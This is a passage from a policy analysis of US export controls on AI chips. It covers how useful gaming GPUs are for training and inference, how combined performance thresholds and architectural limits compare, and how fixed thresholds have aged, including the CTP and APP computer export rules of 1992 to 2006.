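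IAPS wrote that the appeal of gaming cards would depend largely on the alternatives, including Chinese chips, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Smuggling has since turned out to be a very large one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving. At IAPS's ratio of three gaming cards to one H100, 660,000 H100s could do the training work of about 2 million gaming cards, so a buyer with access to smugglers has little reason to build a cluster of RTX 5090s. Better enforcement against smuggling would make gaming cards more attractive again.

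The RTX 5090D V2, the best gaming card that Nvidia designed to be sold freely in China, has less memory and slower matrix units than the RTX 5090. But the study came before practical 4-bit training, which avoids the RTX 5090's half-speed limit and could narrow the gap that IAPS expected to widen.

### Training over slow networks

All of these results are for cards that share a computer or a fast local network. Gaming cards are mostly spread across homes and small offices, so their total usefulness also depends on methods for training over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies linking several of their own data centers from communities pooling their hardware online. Gaming cards matter mainly for the community projects.

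The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Each group of chips gets a full copy of the model and different training text.
2. Each group trains on its own for a set number of steps, such as 100 or 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the groups average these changes.
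4. The software uses the average to update the shared model, gives every group the new version and starts the next round.

Exchanging data once every 500 steps, instead of after every step, cuts total traffic by a factor of 500. Averaging the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model over a home connection takes 37 minutes, or about 4.5 seconds per step when spread over 500 steps. Developers can reduce the traffic further by sending numbers with fewer bits or only the largest changes.

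Training in separate groups makes the model somewhat worse, because the groups' copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a normal run for the same quality. Waiting longer between exchanges also lowers quality. In one set of tests in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), moving from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges raised hardware use from 36 to 85 percent. But perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose from 18.65 to 28.17, which is a large loss of quality.

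DiLoCo's second drawback for owners of gaming cards is that every group must hold the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) points out that at large scale this assumes servers such as those with eight H100s. Each participant could instead hold only a few layers, but then results would have to cross the internet for every batch.

The table lists the largest known pretraining runs over the internet. The operation counts for the first two are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

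| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data center chips: up to 20 participants, usually with eight B200s each |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | Probably data center chips |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1 | 6 × 10²² | Data center chips: up to 112 H100s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²² | Gaming cards, workstation cards and L40Ss |

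Consilience's developers used a method in which each participant holds the full model. The model's training state would fill about 640 GB, far more than a gaming PC's graphics cards can hold.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) shows how well slow links can work when each participant has a powerful server. In each round, participants trained alone for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent in the older INTELLECT-1 run. Each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update and shortened those to 2 bits. The resulting model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of about the same size that Meta had trained in a data center three years earlier.

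Pluralis-8B is the only one of the four that relied on smaller cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) split the model into seven groups of layers and compressed the data passing between them by a factor of 100. The public run lasted 40 days, and participants needed at least 24 GB of card memory and a 200-megabit connection. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training. The model's final error was slightly higher than in a data center run using the same compression.

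Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, says the hardware was mostly consumer GPUs, but it counts workstation cards as consumer GPUs. Of the 330 computers that volunteers contributed over the whole run, 55 percent had RTX 4090s or 5090s. Only about 60 of the volunteers' computers took part at any one time, alongside 44 that Pluralis ran itself, apparently with cards as fast as the RTX PRO 6000. Judging by the published speeds, gaming cards supplied only about 13 percent of the total computing power around the end of May.

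For each unit of theoretical speed, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. By that measure, about 26 H100s in one room would have matched its pace. That is impressive for a network of strangers, but it would not worry a government trying to limit leading models.

### Frontier pretraining

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Pluralis-8B used about 15 times less than Covenant-72B. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold per year and frontier runs about fivefold. At those rates, the two would meet in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because the organizers would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have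 done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, about as many as GPT-4's training took.

A government or large company could instead put its gaming cards in one place. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers of late 2025 could perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful training operations per second. Matching that would take about 1.6 million RTX 5090s at 192 trillion operations per second each, which is more cards than stockpilers would collect in many of IAPS's simulated futures. The cards would fill 200,000 eight-card servers and draw about 900 megawatts, not counting cooling, CPUs or networking. Based on rated power and the speeds above, an RTX 5090 uses about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same useful work, and newer data center chips are more efficient than the H100.

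The speed per card would also be lower than in the Puro-2B run. Efficiency had already fallen by a fifth between 24 and 96 cards, even though the model was small enough to train without splitting its matrices. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and many are mixtures of experts, which need more communication between cards.

Hardware failures become routine at this size. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, as Avraham and colleagues note. That is one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a run on 12,000 gaming cards would be interrupted about every four hours, and a run on 1.6 million cards about every two minutes. Comparable figures for gaming cards in large clusters are hard to find, but the cards probably fail more often, since makers design them for a few hours of play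 per day.

Training methods that require less communication between chips can reduce the time lost when chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates 2.4 million data center chips that each fail about once a year. When all the chips had to work in step, the system spent only 40 percent of its time on useful work, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that never wait for one another raised the figure to 86 percent. A cluster of gaming cards could use the same approach, but each group would still need enough memory and fast enough links to train a complete copy of the model.

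### Smaller pretraining

For models with up to about 10 billion parameters, gaming cards are a practical substitute for data center chips. The same 96 cards could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 37 days at the speed they reached for Puro-2B. They would draw about 55 kilowatts and fit into 12 servers, which a university department or small company could house.

*Asuka-FM* (2026) trained an image model on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours for about $49. The gaming card was almost twice as fast as an A40, a data center card from an older generation.

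An export rule that exempts gaming cards therefore does very little to stop a country from training small specialized models. Controlling the RTX 5090 but not cheaper cards wouldn't do much either.

### Inference

A gaming card works best with a model that fits in its own memory. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that an RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits took 0.45 seconds to begin answering 8,000-token prompts, while an RTX 5060 Ti took almost 10 seconds. Adding a second card raised tokens per second by only 14 to 57 percent, depending on the model, because the cards had to keep exchanging data.

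Large models are harder to run on consumer cards. One with 550 billion parameters fills 275 GB even at 4 bits, so it needs at least nine RTX 5090s. A model can be split across computers connected over the internet, but it runs slowly. BigScience's *Petals*, an older volunteer project, ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at up to six tokens per second for a single user. That speed might be acceptable to someone at home but is too slow for a company serving millions of customers.

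### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning uses relatively little data, so slow hardware is much less of a problem. A single RTX 4090 could process 10 million tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes. When Schultheis and Alistarh used their software to fine-tune Llama 2 7B in 8 bits on school mathematics problems, its score without worked examples rose from 6 to about 37 percent. Anyone who can download a capable open model can adapt it this way, and with only a few cards, power supply and hardware failures are not much of an obstacle.

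Gaming cards could help train much stronger models through reinforcement learning, because most of the computing goes into generating attempts at problems. The computers that generate the attempts do not have to exchange gradients and can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. In INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of this kind that Epoch AI found, more than 800 computers contributed to training a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 64 GB, so three RTX 5090s could hold it with memory to spare.

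A company with a limited supply of controlled chips could divide the work in the same way, using H100s to update the model and gaming cards, which are exempt from the controls, to generate the attempts. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, the gaming cards would do up to 80 percent of the computing. The arrangement works less well for models too large to fit on a few cards, but it avoids the gaming card's greatest weakness, its slow links.

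## Rules that combine metrics or limit chip architecture

A threshold for total processing performance (TPP) covers the fastest gaming cards, while a test for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not. The HBM test would have covered a few older gaming cards, but their TPPs are very low. Because the metrics misclassify different cards, a rule that combines two of them can be more accurate than either alone. Two researchers at Princeton University have proposed limiting features inside the chip, so that gaming chips would be poor at AI by design.

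### "And" rules and "or" rules

An "and" rule controls only chips that reach every limit in the rule, while an "or" rule controls any chip that reaches at least one. Adding a limit can therefore only reduce the number of controlled products under "and" and only increase it under "or." A regulator would prefer "and" if it worried mainly about restricting gaming cards, and "or" if it worried mainly about missing AI chips.

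The choice between "and" and "or" also determines how easily a chipmaker can avoid the controls. Under an "and" rule, the maker needs to lower only one metric and can pick the one its customers will miss least. The 2022 rule joined TPP and link speed with "and," so Nvidia only had to slow the links on the H800. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used "or," Nvidia would also have had to cut the chip's TPP by 70 percent.

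CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* describes the options BIS had before it dropped the interconnect limit. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the think tank, thought a limit on computing power alone would be simpler than finding a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth." According to the article, such a limit would also cover less powerful chips and could affect gaming hardware, then a market worth $40 billion a year. BIS chose this limit, and the RTX 4090 became a controlled product.

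The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy allows easier review only for chips below its limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Although the policy joins these limits with "and", it works as an "or" rule for chipmakers, because a chip that reaches either limit loses the easier treatment.

Entry 3A090 mixes the two types. BIS joined its tiers with "or," but the lower tiers apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers that meet both a minimum TPP and a minimum performance density. The AI OVERWATCH Act, now before Congress, also joins several limits with "or" but exempts products outside the data center category. Of the nine gaming cards and data center chips in the test set, it would misclassify only the L20. Without the exemption, it would also control the RTX 5090, whose memory bandwidth is above the bill's limit.

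### Four rules applied to the test chips

The table applies four rules without any exemption based on a product's purpose. The thresholds are a TPP of 4,800, a density of 5.92 and an interconnect speed of 600 GB per second, all from past or present US rules. The error counts leave out the workstation card, because people could reasonably disagree about how a rule should treat it, and the Mac, because it is neither a gaming card nor a data center chip.

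| Product | TPP alone | TPP or density | TPP and HBM | TPP and fast interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H200 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H100 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A100 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H20 | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared |
| L20 | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared | Wrongly spared |
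| RTX 5090 | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Spared | Spared |
| RTX 4090 | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Spared | Spared |
| RTX 5080 | Spared | Wrongly caught | Spared | Spared |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Caught | Caught | Spared | Spared |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| **Wrongly caught (of 3)** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wrongly spared (of 6)** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

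Apple does not publish the area of the Mac's chip. To reach a density of 5.92 with a TPP of about 900, the chip would have to be smaller than about 150 square millimeters, but it is far larger.

Adding density with "or" makes the result worse. Every test chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 also has a density of at least 5.92, so the combined rule gives the same results here as density alone.

The two "and" rules exempt all three gaming cards and still cover every data center chip that TPP alone covered. The interconnect version is easier to avoid. It is essentially the 2022 rule, which Nvidia avoided with the A800 and H800. The HBM version would have covered both chips because they had HBM. Nvidia could still have replaced the memory, but the chips would then have been much worse for customers who generate text.

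Both rules also exempt some AI products that TPP alone would catch, including the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000. The chip company Groq built its first processor without HBM and keeps the model in memory on the processor itself. Groq serves language models on large numbers of these chips, each with a TPP of about 6,000.

### Changing the thresholds

None of the four rules covers the H20 or L20, because both chips have TPPs far below 4,800. BIS could not lower a limit based on TPP alone without restricting more gaming cards. But the TPP threshold can be much lower if a second condition already exempts those cards.

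| Rule | Wrongly caught (of 3) | Wrongly spared (of 6) | What a maker must give up to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 2,200 and HBM | 0 | 1 (L20) | HBM, or a TPP above 2,200 |
| TPP of 10,000 or HBM | 0 | 1 (L20) | HBM, and any TPP above 10,000 |
| TPP of 1,600 and 40 GB of memory | 0 | 0 | Memory above 40 GB, or a TPP above 1,600 |

The HBM test alone also misses only the L20, but adding a minimum TPP of 2,200 avoids controlling some chips outside the test set by mistake. The minimum excludes the Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming card with HBM and a TPP of only about 430. It also excludes the V100, one of the old server chips that BIS did not want to control, which has a TPP of 2,000. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, is just above the minimum.

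Under the rule "TPP of 10,000 or HBM," a maker can't avoid control by changing the memory alone. To exempt an H100, Nvidia would have to replace its HBM and also cut its TPP by 37 percent. A regulator could combine the two rules and control any chip with a TPP of at least 10,000, plus any chip with HBM and a TPP of at least 2,200. That rule would still exempt the Radeon VII and the V100. Its main drawback is that it would exempt every chip with a TPP below 10,000 that uses ordinary graphics memory, including the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000.

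The 40 GB rule sorts all nine products correctly, and its minimum TPP excludes the Mac but not Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the DGX Spark, assuming the shortcut for zeros, which gives a TPP of about 2,000. The L20's TPP is 1,912, so any minimum low enough to cover the L20 would also cover the DGX Spark.

A yes-or-no condition such as HBM is easy to check but can't be used to rank the chips that meet it. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five memory stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. Both chips have HBM and the same TPP and density, so a government that wanted to treat them differently would need a limit on memory capacity or bandwidth.

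An "and" rule is also weaker when buyers can divide work between different products. A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit, as Red Hat's *Designing distributed AI inference* (2026) explains. During decoding, it generates the answer, and memory bandwidth usually matters more.

Meta's *Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) describes plans to run prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines, which could let the company use hardware with fast arithmetic for prefill and hardware with fast memory for decoding. Under the rule "TPP of 4,800 and HBM," a Chinese company could do the same with uncontrolled products, processing prompts on a fast chip with ordinary graphics memory and generating the answers on H20s. The rule would cover both chips if it used "or" instead of "and."

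None of these rules stops a buyer from combining weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls themselves provide no way to prevent this.

### Simulated chips that comply with the rules

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied what engineers could achieve if they designed a chip around the US rules from the start. The rules they considered limit TPP, performance density and device bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other devices). They worked out which design parameters these rules restrict and explored the designs that remain legal. In this kind of study, researchers vary parameters such as the number of arithmetic units or the size of the on-chip memory, and use a model to estimate how fast each combination would run a given program, so they don't have to build the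 chips.

Their optimized designs complied with the rules but were up to 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding than a baseline chip that the rules restrict. The larger gain in decoding makes sense because none of the three limits covers memory bandwidth, so a designer can speed up decoding by giving a compliant chip faster memory, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The 4 percent gain is harder to explain, because prefill depends on arithmetic speed. But TPP measures only peak speed, and Epoch AI notes that a logic die's performance also depends on how well the chip keeps its arithmetic units supplied with data. In one training test, an A100 reached 41 percent of its peak. A redesigned chip with a TPP just below 4,800, about 4 percent less than the A100's, would be 4 percent faster if it reached 44 percent of its own peak.

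In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), a talk based on this research, Ning argued that existing policies also make chips more expensive to manufacture. His doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), proposes an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators start from the features that make a chip good at the work they want to restrict.

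The main evidence for this approach is that combined limits predict a chip's performance better than a limit on TPP alone. Designs with the same TPP can differ greatly in how fast they run a language model, so a TPP limit is a poor guide to what a buyer can do with the chip. Ning and Wentzlaff found that combining performance metrics with architectural constraints made the distribution of results up to 42.4 times narrower than theoretical computing performance did alone. With that maximum improvement, designs whose times for a task differed by 42 milliseconds under a TPP limit would differ by about 1 millisecond under a combined limit.

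Real chips show the same effect on a smaller scale. The H20 and L20 have similar TPPs, but their memory bandwidths limit them to 500 and 108 tokens per second, respectively, when running an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights for a single user. The RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and L20 have TPPs ranging from 1,912 to 5,285, but their bandwidths are similar, and so are their maximum speeds of 126, 120 and 108 tokens per second. A regulator could therefore predict speed on this task well from bandwidth alone, but not from TPP alone.

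The figure of 42.4 is the best case. A narrow distribution makes performance predictable but does not make it low, so a regulator would still have to decide how much AI performance to allow.

### What a gaming chip could do without

Ning and Wentzlaff argue that regulators could specify gaming-focused chips that are inherently limited in AI performance. They also argue that architectural features could replace the marketing test and put data center and other chips under one set of rules. A maker could then no longer change a chip's status by marketing it differently. The approach would work best if it limited features that AI needs much more than games do. Nvidia's published designs give an idea of how much different limits could achieve.

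Matrix units are the obvious candidate for an architectural limit, since conventional graphics barely use them. Without them, an RTX 5090 would have only its ordinary units, which can perform 105 trillion operations per second. When results are summed in 32 bits, removing the matrix units would cut the card's peak speed by half for 16-bit training, by three-quarters for 8-bit and by 94 percent for 4-bit.

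Even then, the card would have a third of the A100's 16-bit speed, and no rule could lower that speed without slowing conventional games too. The card's TPP would still be 3,354, higher than the H20's, because the formula weights 32-bit arithmetic so heavily. A direct limit on matrix units would reflect the loss of AI performance better than TPP does.

Removing the matrix units would also disable DLSS. A milder rule could cap matrix speed at the level of the RTX 5070, which runs DLSS 4. An RTX 5090 under that cap would keep about 30 percent of its 8-bit speed.

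Rules could also limit on-chip memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each processor block in an Nvidia chip has its own registers and a small memory that serves as both cache and shared workspace. Matrix units depend on this local storage to reuse numbers.

1. To produce a square piece of the result with *b* rows and *b* columns, a processor block keeps *b*² running totals in local storage.
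2. At each step, it loads *b* numbers from each of the two matrices. At 16 bits, that is 4*b* bytes.
3. It multiplies every number from one matrix by every number from the other and adds the products to the totals, which takes 2*b*² operations.
4. It therefore performs 2*b*² ÷ 4*b* = *b*/2 operations for each byte it loads.

A piece with 128 rows and columns needs 64 kilobytes for its 32-bit totals and allows 64 operations per byte loaded. With a quarter of the storage, the piece shrinks to 64 rows and columns, and the chip must load twice as much data for the same arithmetic. If the larger caches can't deliver it fast enough, the matrix units sit idle. Games also use local storage, for example to hold parts of the images that cover surfaces, so a regulator would need tests on real games before choosing a limit.

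A cap on memory bandwidth would slow decoding in direct proportion, but it would also affect players. Matthew Graham of the design software company Cadence says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Drives More Realistic Gaming* that consumers pay to get the fastest memory in their graphics card or console. Still, early reviews of the RTX 5090D V2 suggest that a moderate cut may do them little harm.

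A rule could instead exempt chips that contain graphics-only circuits, but this would not work well because some data center chips have them too. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia puts ray tracing units, which calculate how light travels through a scene, in its desktop and workstation products and in some data center GPUs. The L20 shares its die design with the RTX 4090, so it would probably qualify for the exemption.

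### Weak points of architectural limits

The Princeton study measured inference, while many proposed limits are about training. Prefill is more like training than decode is, but it does not involve calculating gradients or exchanging them with other chips. A set of constraints that predicts prefill speed very well could therefore predict training speed much less accurately, especially for a run on thousands of chips.

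The decoding result is more relevant to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 80 percent of its chip time generating attempts at problems. If a redesigned chip is 27 percent faster at that and 4 percent faster at everything else, it does about 22 percent more work per day. A rule that allows faster decoding can therefore allow faster training of this kind.

Makers would also redesign their chips again. The narrow distributions describe only the designs in the study, and a company facing a new rule would look for others. If regulators capped matrix units, for example, Nvidia could make the ordinary units faster at 16 bits, as it did with the A100, whose ordinary units are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 32. Doubling the 16-bit speed of the RTX 5090's ordinary units would give 210 trillion operations per second, as many as its matrix units now perform with 32-bit totals. TPP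 avoids this problem because it counts operations regardless of which circuit performs them. An architectural limit would probably work better as an addition to TPP than as a replacement.

Inspectors would also need more information. For chips under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires exporters to report TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity, and an independent laboratory must confirm these figures. Exporters must also report peak power use and explain any change in a product's specifications since its launch. BIS could therefore check most combined rules with procedures it already has.

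Internal features would take more work to check. A laboratory can estimate the size of a cache by reading increasingly large data sets until the chip slows down, and it can time the matrix units with a simple program. But these tests can't show whether a missing feature is absent from the silicon or only switched off in software. To find out, BIS would need design documents, which companies guard closely, or someone would have to take a sample apart and examine it under a microscope.

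The approach could also make gaming cards more expensive. Nvidia spreads the cost of a die design over several products. If the law required gaming chips to have fewer matrix units or less local storage, Nvidia would have to design a separate die for them or permanently disable part of a shared one. The first option adds engineering costs, and the second wastes silicon, a side effect Ning wants to avoid.

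As games use more neural networks, regulators could raise a limit on matrix units to meet the games' needs, but this would also allow chips that are better at AI. Limits on memory capacity and links between chips have less of this problem, because a network that helps draw a frame has to be small enough to run on one card in a few milliseconds.

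## How fixed thresholds age

A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. Gaming cards get faster until some of them reach it, and better training methods make the cards still below it more useful for AI. Raising the threshold would avoid restricting gamers' cards but would also remove controls on more capable hardware, while lowering it would account for better software but restrict more gamers. US officials faced a similar choice with whole computers in the 1990s, and raised one limit almost a thousandfold in ten years.

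### The growing gap between data center chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years since 2007. That is growth of 62 percent a year, compared with about 23 percent for memory capacity and bandwidth. They note that adding 16-bit circuits and then matrix units raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Nvidia can't repeat that gain by adding the same features. Since the V100 of 2017, its first data center chip with matrix units, 16-bit speed has grown 20-fold, or about 45 percent a year.

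As the best chips improve, a fixed limit leaves foreign buyers further behind. When Nvidia prepared the H20 for China in late 2023, the H100 had 6.7 times its total processing performance (TPP). By 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the H20's TPP, although the thresholds had not changed. Approval of the H200 for some customers cut the gap to 3.54 times. The 2022 rule would have left the same gap, because it let Nvidia export the H800 with the H100's full TPP. If the best American chip improved by 62 percent a year and the H200 remained the best chip allowed for export, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about four years.

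The gap in TPP per dollar is smaller. The B300 provides 5.16 times as much as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Both comparisons also assume that the controls work and that buyers can't get similar chips from companies outside US control.

### When gaming cards reach 4,800

Growth rates for gaming cards alone are hard to find. Baily and colleagues, cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, found growth of 23 percent a year across mobile, desktop, workstation and data center GPUs, but they left out matrix units, which determine a modern card's TPP.

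Nvidia's specifications allow a more direct estimate. The last two digits of a card's model number show its place in the series, with 60 for cheaper cards, 70 for the mid-range and 80 for the high end. The table compares the TPP of cards in each position across four generations. The last column assumes that the average growth rate since the first generation continues.

| Position in the series | 2018–19 | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2025 | Growth per year | Reaches 4,800 |
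|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top card | 1,720 | 2,280 | 5,285 | 6,700 | 24% | 2022 |
| 80 | 1,290 | 1,900 | 3,120 | 3,600 | 18% | About 2027 |
| 70 | 960 | 1,300 | 1,870 | 1,980 | 12% | About 2033 |
| 60 | 830 | 820 | 970 | 1,230 | 7% | About 2047 |

Mid-range cards have improved much more slowly than data center chips, so they should stay below the 4,800 threshold for several more years. The RTX 5080's successor is the next card likely to reach it.

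The date when mid-range cards reach the threshold of 4,800 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At the 23 percent a year that Baily and colleagues found, the 70-class card would reach it in 2029. At the data center rate, it would do so in early 2027. But the RTX 5070 scores only 6 percent more than the RTX 4070, and at that pace the card would not reach the threshold until the 2050s. A design change could also bring the date forward: if Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, as it did in the B300, the 70-class score would immediately rise by half, and the card would reach the threshold around 2029.

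A memory threshold would age more slowly for these cards. Between the RTX 2070 and the RTX 5070, TPP doubled, while memory capacity rose from 8 to 12 GB and bandwidth from 448 to 672 GB per second. At that pace, a 70-class card would reach the bandwidth limit in the bills before Congress, 1,400 GB per second, around 2037. It would reach 40 GB of memory around 2044. The top cards would reach these limits much sooner. The RTX 5090 already exceeds the bandwidth limit, and its successor could have more than 40 GB.

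### Better software for exempt hardware

A card's TPP stays the same after it is sold, but the card can become more useful for AI. The main example in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent may have trained on H20s. The researchers credit several techniques, including the mixture-of-experts design, shorter number formats and software that divides the training state among many chips. Anyone can use these techniques on exempt hardware.

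Gupta and colleagues also describe how Nvidia's driver prevented RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, so the data had to pass through the computer's main processor. In June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that removed the restriction. This made cards that buyers already owned better suited to training AI models together, but no hardware threshold could have captured the change because only the software was different.

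DeepSeek-V3 took less than a fifth as many operations to train as GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. This gives a rough idea of how much training methods can improve, though a comparison of two models can't establish a general rate. The drop is large compared with the growth in the TPP of a 70-class gaming card, which is only about 22 percent in 21 months.

These improvements also help companies with the best chips, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap between countries. They matter more if a government wants to keep others from reaching a particular level of capability, because reaching it takes less and less hardware.

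### Computer export limits from 1992 to 2006

Before the controls on AI chips, the United States limited exports of fast computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for Congress's research service, traces how the thresholds changed. The table shows the thresholds above which exporters needed a license. From 1996 on, the figures are for a group of countries that included China and Russia.

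| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled slightly more slowly, about every 17 months since 2007. Each increase in the limit freed computers that had become ordinary, but the next processors exceeded the new limit. CCIA (2000), a computer industry group, welcomed one increase as "a temporary reprieve." *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS), raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, again citing advances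 in technology. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 limit.

Apple released the Power Mac G4 in August 1999, before a planned increase in the export notification threshold took effect. TechJunkie gives the 450-megahertz version a score of 2,775 MTOPS. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, and the sale needed a license if any of four departments objected. The government had decided in July to raise the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999).

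Hoydysh told the Senate in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh* (2000) that Apple could not sell the G4 in those countries until January, and that IBM had the same problem with a home computer. He spoke for a coalition of computer makers that included both companies. The law required a notice rather than banning the sales, but a notice for each buyer is hardly practical for a product sold in shops. Today's notices for the RTX 4090 have the same problem.

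Sony's PlayStation 2 came under Japanese export controls a few months later. The trade ministry had restricted the console in March 2000 because of its encryption, according to Hong (2000), and added restrictions in April because its parts might be useful in weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* describes officials' concern that the console's fast image processing could help guide missiles. Japanese law required a license to export more than $472 worth of such goods. The console cost $376, so a traveler could take one abroad without a license but needed one to take two.

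Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* reports that the ministry simplified the procedure within days and that the minister called the console "a general-purpose product." The case shows how a control on military technology can apply to a toy, although it did not involve CTP. Japan could correct the problem much faster than the United States, where even the president had to wait six months by law.

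### The change to Adjusted Peak Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes flaws in the CTP formula that higher limits did not fix. The formula counted operations on short numbers, and makers of cheap processors had added circuits for these operations to speed up sound and video. As a result, it overstated some computers' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate ordinary machines from the specialized vector computers that mattered more for national security.

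The new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), was easier to calculate. It counted only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gave vector processors three times the weight of others. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, 40 countries that coordinate export controls, set the main limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected license applications for such computers to fall by about 90 percent.

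Officials had also considered counting processors or including memory and interconnect bandwidth, but found that these options were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

APP sorted computers better than CTP, but its limit still became outdated, and governments raised it several times. Its main improvement was to leave out short number formats, which had inflated CTP but had little value for scientific computing. The same change would not help with AI chips, because AI training relies on those formats. TPP therefore has to count them, even though gaming cards have the same circuits.

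### Moving the threshold

A government could review the threshold on a schedule or tie it to something that changes, such as the best chip on sale, popular gaming cards or the efficiency of training methods. The table shows where a threshold of 4,800 set in October 2022 would stand in December 2026 under different rules. The chip-based rules keep the ratio that 4,800 had to the H100 or the RTX 3060 in 2022. The algorithm rule divides the threshold by 5.4 every 21 months, based on the comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The last two columns use the three gaming cards and six data center chips in the test set.

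| Rule | TPP threshold in 2026 | Gaming cards wrongly caught | Data center chips wrongly spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4,800 | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | H20, L20 |
| Best chip, highest score | 18,200 | None | H200, H100, A100, H20, L20 |
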